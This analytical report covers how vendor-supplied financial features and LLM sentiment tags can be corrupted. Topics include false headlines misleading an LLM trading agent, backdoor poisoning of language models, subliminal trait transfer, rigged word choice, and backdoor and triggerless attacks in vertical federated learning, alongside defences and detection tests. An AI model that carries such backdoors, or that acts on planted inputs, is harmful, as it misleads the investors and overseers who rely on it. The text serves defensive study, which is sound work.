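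A single altered day would hardly affect the new model. In the earlier example, where the return is r = 0.1s + e, the fitted slope is 0.1(1 − 2f) if a random share f of the stored scores have the wrong sign. Ten stocks produce about 2,500 scores in a year of daily data. With one score reversed, the slope is 0.09992 instead of 0.1, and even with 10% reversed it is still 0.08. An attack that causes large losses on the day can therefore be almost harmless as poisoning. Serious damage through training would require an attacker to alter headlines for months, or a vendor to score many years of stories with software that the alterations can fool.

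Some trading systems can retain a false headline without retraining. Ren and colleagues discuss language-model agents that place orders and keep notes between sessions. In their fictional example, an agent reads an altered headline about an Nvidia upgrade on day 1 and notes that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review.

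Ren and colleagues recommend recording the source and arrival time of every input, so that a reviewer can see that the headline was never in the original news feed. The reviewer can then rerun the day 5 decision with and without the headline. This isolates the headline's effect on one decision, which comparing two 14-month returns cannot do. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so the reviewer would have to run both versions several times.

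### Cleaning the text before scoring

The obvious defence is to undo the alterations before a model reads the text. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that changes Cyrillic lookalikes back into Latin letters. It defeated their attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, which is negligible for a fund that trades once a day. But the test was easy, because the program reversed the same list of substitutions that the attack had used.

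Other characters can also pass for letters, such as a vertical bar for a lowercase L. A program that changed every bar into an L would damage genuine headlines, such as one from Refinitiv in which a bar separates "J.P. Morgan" from "Software". Unicode normalisation, a standard procedure that merges different codes for the same character, doesn't help either, because it treats the Cyrillic А and the Latin A as different letters. A program could flag words that mix two alphabets, but an attacker can write Exxon Mobil's stock symbol, XOM, entirely in Cyrillic. To catch that, the program would also have to compare each word with the rest of the headline.

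Hidden text also comes in several forms. A program can delete text that a web page marks as hidden, but an attacker can instead shrink the text to nothing or give it the colour of the background. Software can also display the page and read the text from an image of it, which is closer to what a person sees. Rizvani and colleagues mention research that found this unreliable too.

Many users would have to add such checks themselves. Rizvani and colleagues examined the mid-2025 versions of four popular libraries for extracting text from web pages. Three kept hidden text by default, the fourth removed only some of it, and none converted lookalike letters. The trading platforms QuantConnect, OpenBB and Backtrader did not remove the alterations either. The researchers warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

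They also advise vendors to disclose how they clean text and to keep each headline both in raw form and as a reader would see it. A vendor that keeps the raw text can rescore old headlines when its cleaning improves, although buyers would still need the original scores for their backtests.

Cleaning does not stop a false report written in ordinary words. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested such reports on a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, across about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of attempts on average, compared with 14% for messages that tried to give it new instructions. Two messages of about 30 words succeeded every time with all 15 stocks. Removing signs of credibility, such as a named source or the word "BREAKING", cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the false claim was the same.

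That last test includes the kind of comparison that the headline study lacks. The agent kept its original decision when it read the same claim without those signs, so random variation in its answers cannot explain the 100% result. A larger model, GPT-4o, still changed its decision in 93% of attempts with false factual reports, and GPT-5 did no better.

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that examines only the text cannot distinguish an invented report from a genuine one with similar wording. It must also check where the report came from, or whether the market is behaving as it would if the report were true. Jakob's press release contained no strange characters or hidden phrases. Nasdaq learned from Emulex that it was false, 59 minutes after Internet Wire had published it.

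## Sentiment tags from biased or compromised language models

A genuine headline can also get a wrong sentiment tag if the language model that scores it is biased or has been tampered with. Checking where the story came from won't catch the error, because only the tag is wrong.

### How a model turns a headline into a number

The simulated fund in the headline experiment used FinBERT, a classifier. FinBERT splits a headline into words and parts of words, represents each as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through twelve layers of calculation that adjust each list based on the surrounding words. It then outputs the probabilities that the headline is positive, negative or neutral. If these are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, a vendor can subtract the negative from the positive and deliver a score of 0.60.

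A chat model has no dedicated sentiment output, so the user has to ask for a verdict. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They scored YES (good) as 1, UNKNOWN as 0 and NO (bad) as −1, and averaged the scores if a company had several headlines in one trading period.

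### Hindsight and familiar names

Either type of score depends on the model's training text, which may cover events after the headline appeared. Glasserman and Lin give the example of a neutral headline saying that Google would announce its third-quarter 2019 results the next day. A model trained on later reports of poor results might label the headline bad news, which is look-ahead bias. Glasserman and Lin also describe a "distraction effect", in which general associations with a company affect the score. Google did well in 2019 as a whole, so the model might label the same headline good news.

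To measure the two effects, the researchers scored each headline twice, once as published and once with the company's name and products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They then simulated buying shares after good news and selling short after bad news, holding each position for about a day and ignoring trading costs. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so hindsight could help only with headlines published up to then.

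| Headlines | Period | Average daily return with names | Without names | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, 6,723 companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, 678 large companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
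| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

Trades based on the named headlines earned less in the earlier period, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced returns more than hindsight raised them. But the test measures only the combined effect, so hindsight may still have influenced GPT-3.5 considerably.

One headline reported that Pfizer was to buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 labeled it negative for Allergan when the text included the company's name and positive when it didn't. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell when the deal collapsed six months later. Knowledge of the collapse from its training data may have influenced the negative label, though a single example can't prove it.

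GPT-3.5 was also more likely to give a definite verdict on well-known companies. Up to September 2021, the companies it rated good or bad in the web headlines had average market values of $35 billion and $42 billion, compared with $18 billion for the rest. The pattern continued after the training data ended, so hindsight can't fully explain it. Large companies may make more newsworthy headlines.

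Glasserman and Lin partly blame overconfidence. In the web headlines up to September 2021, the average loss was 2.42% when the named version's verdict was wrong and the anonymous version's was neutral, and 0.97% in the reverse case. However, the same table lists a gain of 2.78% and a loss of 0.04% for cases where one version was right and the other wrong. The two trades are exact opposites in those cases, so the gain and loss should be equal. Because of this error in the table, the overconfidence explanation is less certain than the trading results.

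GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a newer one may have memorized more about individual events, so hindsight could affect its scores more than distraction does. If a vendor rescored an archive going back to 2000 with a current model, the model's training data would overlap with nearly all of the archive, and the buyer could run an unbiased backtest only on a short recent period.

### When a loss gets smaller

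A model can also misread financial language. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, November 2026) tested whether FinBERT detects when a sentence keeps its form but reverses its meaning. The test started with 657 sentences from three public collections of financial news and tweets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 317 that named a company and gave a figure for its performance. It then replaced a key term with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", and left the names and numbers unchanged.

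FinBERT gave 288 of the 317 altered sentences (90.9%) the same label as the originals. It rated a rise in Neste Oil's operating profit as positive, and still did so when the sentence was altered to describe a rise in operating cost. It rated both a 16% drop in the Austrian postal company's earnings and a 16% drop in its losses as negative. Its label did change when growth in the profit of Marimekko, a Finnish design company, became growth in its loss.

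FinBERT's label stayed the same for 94% of the sentences it had first rated negative and 89.7% of those it had rated positive. Cioboata and Bildea write that positive sentences were the most vulnerable, which contradicts these figures, although the gap is small enough to be chance. FinBERT was the only model in the test that scored sentiment. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B only tried to pick out suitable sentences. They matched Gemini's choices 65% and 58% of the time, which does not measure how well they score sentiment.

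FinBERT's true error rate on such sentences is probably below 90.9%. The study counts every unchanged label as a mistake, but reports no check by human readers that each altered sentence meant the opposite of the original. It also does not check whether FinBERT's first label was right. If FinBERT mislabeled the original, the same label could be correct for the altered sentence.

Still, the examples show that sentiment scores can be wrong even without an attacker. Companies report shrinking losses and rising costs every quarter. A vendor that relied on FinBERT could keep scoring a loss-making company's recovery as bad news, which would bias its scores against such companies. A buyer's model could learn to correct for this only if it also had a feature showing which companies were making losses.

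### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

An attacker may also want to corrupt a scoring model. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. They then adjust the model with smaller, selected datasets, a step called fine-tuning.

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported how much web text an attacker would need to poison a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random words.

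Models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when trained on 250 of the documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest model, which learned from over 20 times as much clean text. An attacker therefore needs no more documents for a larger model within this range, though the biggest commercial models are far larger than any tested.

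A vendor would soon notice gibberish, and it would be little use for manipulating a share price. Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their proportion of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

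An earlier experiment is closer to sentiment scoring. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples could make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. If the phrase were a company's name, the attacker would not need to plant it in the news, because stories about the company would already contain it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German.

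Later evidence on whether backdoors survive clean training is mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in the initial training of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters survived three further stages of clean training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), corrupting 90 of 4,500 fine-tuning examples (2%) planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but a clean round of training on pairs of better and worse answers switched it off. The results are compatible because the backdoors did different things and were planted at different stages. A vendor that adapts a public model to finance can't assume that training on its own clean data will remove a backdoor.

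### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some buyers may use a vendor's machine-generated tags to train their own language models. Researchers call the model that produces the training data the "teacher" and the model trained on it the "student". In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard experiment. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers. The student trains on these numbers without seeing the instruction, and afterwards often shows the same preference.

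A simplified calculation shows how this can happen when both models start from the same base model. Let w be the base model's parameters, and suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its preference by changing them to w + d. For a small d, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix that shows how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step changes its parameters by

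ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with d is η|Jd|², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the two models start from different parameters, the difference between them no longer comes from the preference alone, and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues' original study of subliminal learning found no transfer between models with different starting points. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that transfer can occur without a shared base model, but is much weaker. Their models were small, mostly with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any untreated student did. Among these, the median increase in the probability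 of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting parameters and had read their training text in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Number frequencies alone can therefore pass on a preference.

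The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In one test, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the same general instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they fully fine-tuned a smaller model.

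A model's scores can also pass its traits to a model trained on them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model with a favourite animal scored a student model's lists of invented words or numbers, and training rewarded the student for high scores. The student's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings, but only slightly. A shift within the range they found changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several settings the student's actual answers barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

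Even yes-or-no labels may be enough to pass a bias from one model to another. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a judge model that favoured a particular animal choose between number sequences, then trained a student model on its choices. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student's preference moved towards the judge's favoured animal, and away from it when the researchers swapped the labels, though the effect was weak for pandas.

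This is a minor risk for most buyers of sentiment tags. A regression or a set of decision trees shares no base model with the vendor's language model, so the calculation above doesn't apply to it. A buyer that fine-tunes a language model to reproduce the tags is more exposed, particularly if both firms started from the same public model. None of these experiments used financial tags, so the size of that risk is unknown. The buyer can reduce the risk by starting from a different base model, but this doesn't protect against ordinary bias, because any model can learn to favour a company that the tags favour.

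Using a different base model from the vendor's may not be enough if the vendor also supplies written summaries or explanations. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that models trained on machine-written text could pick up its source model's favourable attitude to the United Kingdom, or to a person such as Ronald Reagan, even when the two models came from different families. This happened after filters had removed text with detectable references to the country or person, and none of the 11 further defences they applied to the data reliably prevented it. A vendor whose model favours one country's companies might pass on that preference in the same way, though they did not test company news.

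The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike in the 250-document study. A dataset of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned worked as well as one of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. Mixing a vendor's text with plenty of text from other sources should therefore weaken this kind of hidden preference, but may do little against a backdoor with a trigger.

### Rigged word choice

An attacker can also distort the output of a sound language model by controlling the software that chooses its words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and this separate software then picks one. In *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (June 2026), Yao, Li and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker makes the software favour words such as "stable" and "upgrade".

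Yao and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct 50 prompts about credit and 50 about investments. The share of favourable keywords rose from 1.2% to 2.2% in the credit answers and from 1.3% to 2.5% in the investment answers. In a 500-word credit assessment, that is 11 favourable words instead of 6. The text kept its watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-made, and none of six detection methods detected the change. The study did not test whether any company would have received a better rating.

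They also argue that a detector would need an impractically large sample. Their formula for the minimum number of words is ln(1/α)/D, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms and D measures how far the manipulation changes the word probabilities. They call a manipulation hard to detect if D is below 0.5. With α = 5% and D = 0.5, the minimum is 3.0/0.5, or six words, so this threshold guarantees only that a detector needs more than six words. Much smaller values of D would make detection harder, as does the fact that auditors seldom know the model's normal probabilities.

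To see whether a customer could escape by changing vendor, they repeated the manipulation on three models:

| Model | Favourable keywords, watermark intact | Favourable keywords, watermark destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| FinGPT-Llama2-7B | 2.2% | 22.6% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that using different vendors cannot reduce the risk, but their comparison is too weak to support this. It uses three prompts per model and does not report each model's normal rate, so the 2.2% for FinGPT may not be an increase. Two of the three models also come from the same family, Qwen.

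More importantly, the researchers controlled the word-choosing software in every test. The general point is plausible, since most language models choose words in much the same way and anyone who controls the software can interfere. But a customer who leaves a compromised vendor is still at risk only if the new vendor is compromised too. If the new vendor has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, switching removes 99% of the risk. If both vendors use the same cloud service, or installed the same corrupted update, switching may not reduce the risk at all. As with copied antivirus labels, the risk depends more on what the vendors share than on how many there are. A customer could also compare two vendors' answers to the same questions, which Yao and colleagues did not test.

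Sentiment tags are easier to check than written advice. FinBERT doesn't generate text, and Glasserman and Lin set GPT-3.5 to return its most likely answer every time. With either approach, the same headline should nearly always get the same score, so a vendor could rerun a sample of headlines on a separate, clean system and look for differences.

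## Malicious feature suppliers in vertical federated learning

Very few experiments on financial models have tested an attacker in a feature vendor's position, who controls some columns of the training table but not the labels. Researchers have tested this position in vertical federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each organisation holds different features of the same people or firms. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), reports that the Chinese bank WeBank uses the method with an invoice agency to build risk models of its business customers.

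In vertical federated learning, one party holds the labels and the others supply only features. Here the bank holds the labels because it knows which firms defaulted. It cannot inspect a supplier's raw data or the software that processes them, as Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) stress in *FILTER*. Similarly, a buyer of sentiment scores cannot see the news text or the scoring method. The experiments also have an advantage over the real cases of restated ratings and false malware labels, because the researchers know which supplier is hostile and can train the same model with and without the attack.

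### One round of training

Suppose that the bank and the invoice agency train a neural network to predict defaults:

1. The two parties find the firms they have in common, using a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal the others, and put them in the same order.
2. For a batch of these firms, each party runs its features through its own local model. The agency sends the bank a short list of numbers for each firm, which serves as a summary of the agency's data. Researchers call this list an embedding.
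3. The bank adds the summaries together or places them side by side, and its part of the model turns them into a prediction.
4. The bank compares the predictions with the labels. For every number in every summary, it calculates how a small increase would change the error. These values are the gradients, and the bank sends the agency its share of them.
5. Both parties adjust their local models to reduce the error, and the next round begins.

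Neither party has the whole model after training, so the agency must send a summary for every new firm the bank wants to assess.

### What the gradients reveal

Liu, Yi and Chen of WeBank showed in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020) that the gradients can reveal the labels. If the bank simply adds up the summaries and converts the totals into probabilities, the gradient for each class is the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the true class, so only the true class has a negative gradient. Suppose the model gives a firm a 90% chance of repaying and a 10% chance of defaulting. The agency receives −0.1 for "repaid" and 0.1 for "defaulted" if the firm repaid, or 0.9 and −0.9 if it defaulted.

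The bank can hide this sign by adding layers of its own between the summaries and the prediction, but similar rows still produce similar gradients. With one linear layer and two classes, let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that the layer gives to the agency's numbers for each class, and p the predicted probability of class 1. The gradient is

(p − 1)(w₁ − w₂) for a firm in class 1, and p(w₁ − w₂) for a firm in class 2.

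The gradients for the two classes point in exactly opposite directions, so an agency that knows one firm's label can work out the label of every other firm in the batch. With more classes or layers, this rule holds only approximately. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assigns two rows to the same class if the cosine similarity of their gradients is above 0.6, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

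Encryption protects the parties' data but doesn't fully solve this problem. In the encrypted methods that Li, Thapa and colleagues (2023) describe in another survey called *Vertical Federated Learning*, the supplier still gets a readable gradient, because it needs one to update its local model. That gradient may combine many rows and so reveal less about each one.

### Planting a backdoor without the labels

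Attackers usually plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, by relabelling rows, but a supplier cannot do this. Liu, Yi and Chen found a method that instead needs one example of the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The attacker saves the gradient that the label holder returns for that example. Whenever a row contains the trigger, the attacker updates its local model with ten times the saved gradient instead of the true one. The local model learns to turn such rows into summaries that push the prediction towards the target class.

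If the label holder has its own layers, those layers could learn that the planted summaries belong to another class. To prevent this, the attacker sends random numbers for the triggered rows during training and sends the planted summaries only once the model is in use.

Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack on photographs with text tags. An honest supplier held 634 image features and the attacker held 1,000 text features. The trigger was a value of 1 in the last text feature, which occurred naturally in 152 of the 60,000 training photographs, mostly pictures of animals. The attacker wanted the model to classify these photographs as buildings and didn't have to alter any photograph.

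*RVFR*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues, repeated this experiment and reported a success rate of 99.3%. The rate fell to 49.3% when there were four suppliers and the attacker held only 500 text features. Xuan and colleagues tried the method on four other datasets. It succeeded between 19% and 99% of the time and lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary rows by 3.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

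Their own attack was more reliable. It first uses the gradients to find rows that already belong to the target class. In some of these rows, amounting to 1% of the training data, it then replaces the attacker's features with those of random rows and adds the trigger. The labels remain correct, but the trigger is the only thing in the attacker's columns that predicts them. The attack worked 99% of the time in the test closest to sentiment scoring, where each of two suppliers held half the text of every film review and the trigger was a fixed word in the middle of a passage.

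*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) tested its attack on a table of advertising data, which is more like a vendor's product than photographs are. The model predicted whether people would click on an advertisement. The attack succeeded 79% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy from 71% to 67%. But in another run with fewer poisoned rows, the attacked model had an accuracy of 74%, higher than without an attack, so differences of three or four points may be chance. Some of the attack's successes may also not be due to the trigger, because there are only two classes and a model that is wrong about 29% of the time will often choose the attacker's class without one.

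The trigger in that test was also crude, since the attacker set half of its numerical features to a value outside their normal range. The label holder could not see this because it received only summaries, but a buyer of ordinary columns could find it with a range check.

*Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the malicious suppliers receive no gradients. Five of ten suppliers worked together, using a few hundred labelled examples. Each trained its own model to recognise the target class, and they voted on which rows to poison. This setup is closer to the position of an ordinary vendor, who also receives no gradients.

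| Attack | Data | Attacker's share | Success rate | Accuracy on ordinary rows, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Half of each image | 95% | 81.0%, 80.7% |
| Xuan and colleagues | Film reviews | Half of each text | 99% | 85.6%, 85.0% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Half of each image | 85% | 81%, 77% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Advertising table | Half of the features | 79% | 71%, 67% |
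| Lee and colleagues | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Five of ten suppliers | 94% | 59.0%, 58.2% |

Attack success rates measured on split images may not carry over to finance. Half a photograph is often enough to identify the object, but a sentiment score that explains 1% of the variance of returns predicts the outcome far less well.

### Attacks without a trigger

All of these attackers interfere with training. Liu, Lou and colleagues argued in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (February 2026) that a supplier does not need to, because the finished model cannot make a prediction without the supplier's help. Their attacker follows the rules throughout training and keeps a copy of the summaries it sends. Summaries of rows with the same label tend to resemble each other, so the attacker can group them and identify each group from one labelled example per class. Once the model is in use, the attacker sends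 a typical summary of the target class instead of the true one for any row it wants misclassified.

Honest suppliers dilute the false summary, so an attacker facing three of them multiplies it by slightly more than three. The attacker also adds a little random noise so that the label holder doesn't receive the same numbers every time. With four suppliers, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on handwritten digits and 93% on photographs. With 32 suppliers, it still succeeded on 54% to 65% of photographs, depending on how the researchers measured success.

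In the four-supplier tests on images, three attacks with triggers succeeded less than 12% of the time. On the advertising table, which had three suppliers, every method succeeded more than 99% of the time. The new attack's advantage in success rate therefore comes entirely from image data. Its main strength on tables is that it leaves nothing to detect in the training data. In the terms used for vendor data, it is input manipulation, although Liu, Lou and colleagues call it a backdoor.

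A vendor of daily scores also takes part in every live prediction. To make a fund buy a share, it can send a positive score that is false, and it doesn't need to sort anything into groups first because everyone knows what a high score means. But it cannot amplify the score as freely. If a model gives equal weight to four vendors whose scores run from −1 to +1, one vendor can raise the average by only 0.25 by changing its score from 0 to 1. Tripling that score would put it outside the allowed range.

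A trigger can overcome this limit because the model learns during training how strongly to react to the trigger. A trigger may therefore be necessary only for a vendor whose score has a small weight.

### Recovering what honest suppliers would have sent

Liu, Yi and Chen tried simple defences, such as adding random noise to the gradients or setting small gradients to zero. Liu, Xie and colleagues compared these with RVFR, their own method, in the repeat of the photograph experiment:

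| Defence | Two suppliers: backdoor success | Two suppliers: ordinary accuracy | Four suppliers: backdoor success | Four suppliers: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 86.6% | 49.3% | 86.4% |
| Noise in the gradients | 35.3% | 82.4% | 31.7% | 85.3% |
| Small gradients set to zero | 23.5% | 84.4% | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| RVFR | 9.5% | 86.2% | 3.6% | 83.5% |

RVFR first trains each supplier's local model separately, so that a hostile supplier cannot affect the others. The label holder then uses all the summaries to learn how those of different suppliers normally relate, treating a small number of rows as outliers. It replaces each row with the closest combination of summaries that fits this pattern. It trains its final model on the repaired rows, and repairs new rows in the same way before making predictions.

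The repair works much like the majority vote among three copies of a score. If three suppliers that should agree send 0.5, 0.5 and −0.9, RVFR chooses the value with the smallest total distance to all three, which is 0.5. With only two suppliers, both values have the same total distance, so this rule can't favor either one.

The mathematical guarantee therefore requires an honest majority, so it doesn't cover the two-supplier test, despite the good result. It also requires that few rows contain poison. Let β be the share of poisoned rows and r the number of independent directions in which honest summaries vary. Even in the most favourable case, the guarantee for learning the pattern holds only if

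β/(1 − β) ≤ 9/(121r)

This allows 6.9% of rows if r = 1 and 1.5% if r = 5. A vendor that edits its whole column far exceeds these limits. The experiment also covers only one dataset and an attacker who did not try to evade the defence.

### Looking for rows that don't fit together

*VFedAD* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for poisoned rows before training, without using labels. It relies on connections between the parties' data. In the paper's example, a hospital and a supermarket hold data on the same people, and someone with diabetes probably buys fewer sweets. VFedAD learns to predict one party's summary of a row from another's. It gives the row a high anomaly score if the prediction is poor or if the row is unlike its nearest neighbours. The label holder can then remove the rows with the highest scores.

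Lai and colleagues consider three kinds of corruption: replacing values with random ones, shuffling rows so that they no longer match the other parties' rows, and changing values to imitate a chosen target. They present a proof that each kind lowers the mutual information between the parties, a measure of how much one party's data reveal about another's. Estimates on a set of images agreed with this result, and they report that the method detects poisoned rows accurately even in complex data.

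A drop in mutual information can be too small for a buyer to notice without an unedited copy for comparison. The mutual information between two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). In the earlier example of an archive with a trace of future returns, the leak lowers ρ² between the edited score and a second vendor's score from 0.800 to 0.792, which reduces the mutual information from 0.805 to 0.785. If two vendors copied their errors from the same source, as antivirus companies did, the mutual information would rise.

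FILTER works near the end of training and doesn't need access to the suppliers' data. It looks for summaries from one supplier that are suspiciously alike, and for rows that the main model fits much better than a second model trained on rows less likely to contain poison. Hu and colleagues tested it on five datasets, two of them tables, and it reduced the success of four attacks to about the level of random guessing. If a label holder discovers a malicious supplier only after training, it can try to remove that supplier's influence from the model. *REMISVFU* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce backdoor success to the natural frequency of the target class, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.5 points.

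Defences that clean up training cannot stop an attacker who behaves honestly until the model is in use. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that eight existing defences had little effect on their attack. They also designed a new defence that examines summaries at prediction time, but it worked poorly on the more complex datasets.

### How an ordinary vendor differs

An ordinary vendor sends finished values and receives no gradients, so it can't see the buyer's model. It may also supply only one feature in a hundred, whereas most of these experiments give the attacker half the features. Market prices give a vendor of news scores a weak substitute for gradients. Subscribers trade on the scores within seconds, so the vendor can watch how strongly prices react, but it can't tell one buyer's model from another's.

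A buyer of scores is also better off than a label holder in a federated model. The buyer can plot the scores, check their range and sometimes read what they were based on, while the label holder receives numbers whose meaning changes as the local models learn.

In one respect, however, a vendor of market data has an easier task than the attackers in these experiments, who work hard to infer the labels. Past share returns are public, so the vendor can choose where in its archive to put a trigger without any feedback from the buyer.

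Real signals in finance are weak, which would help such a vendor. Suppose it uses the trigger described earlier, a rare combination of values, and marks 250 of 250,000 rows, chosen at random from days with above-average returns. If returns are normally distributed, those after the marked rows average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. This is more than twelve standard errors from zero and eight times the size of a typical forecast in the earlier example, where sentiment explained 1% of the variance. A flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, could therefore learn to react strongly to the mark. Yet the marked rows would add only about 0.06 percentage points to R-squared in the backtest, so the buyer would see nothing unusual there. However, none of the experiments above used share returns, and a buyer's filters could remove the marked rows.

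A vendor also serves many subscribers, whereas each experiment has a single victim. A trigger in the archive would reach every subscriber's training table, though it might work in only some of their models. A false live score would reach all the models at once, and the subscribers' combined orders could move the price further than any one fund's could. The vendor could limit the attack to one subscriber by sending it different values, but that subscriber would find the difference if it compared its copy with another's.

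## Detecting corrupted vendor features

A buyer can run most tests for corruption without the vendor's help. The easiest test is to compare two copies of the same data. The slowest may take years of live trading.

### Comparing stored copies

The buyer saves every delivery, later downloads the same history again, and matches the two sets of records by story, company and time. Any changed, added or missing record is a restatement. Ljungqvist and colleagues found the altered I/B/E/S recommendations this way. The most useful copy is a log of the live scores, because the vendor delivered those before anyone knew the returns.

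Many differences between versions of a vendor's data have innocent causes. *Media-Driven High Frequency Trading* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2013) compared RavenPack's releases of April 2009, June 2011 and September 2012 and found 24,963 differences in how the old and new versions classified articles, or about 3%. RavenPack had improved its software, for example by using executives' names and ticker symbols to identify companies.

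The buyer can separate such corrections from a leak by comparing the revisions with later returns. In the earlier example, where the return is r = 0.1s + e and the vendor replaces the score s with s + 0.1e, the new copy looks normal. But a buyer with both copies can subtract the old one from the new one to get 0.1e, which has a correlation of 0.995 with the return. A dozen records would be enough to expose the leak. Honest corrections should correlate far more weakly with the return, since even true sentiment has a correlation of only about 0.1 with it.

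This test misses anything the vendor changed before the buyer's first download. It also misses false live scores that the vendor never revises.

### Watching the distribution

The buyer can also check whether the mix of scores has changed since it trained its model. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) for this. The buyer sorts the values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

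where q is a bin's share of the training data and p its share now. The index is zero if no share has changed, and every change increases it. Suppose that a vendor's tags shift slightly towards the positive:

| Tag | Share in training data, q | Share now, p | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 25% | 0.0091 |
| Neutral | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Positive | 30% | 35% | 0.0077 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0168 |

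Five articles in a hundred have changed from negative to positive, but the population stability index is only about 0.017. Users customarily take no action below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. In this example, a vendor could change almost 12 of every 30 negative tags to positive before the index reached 0.1.

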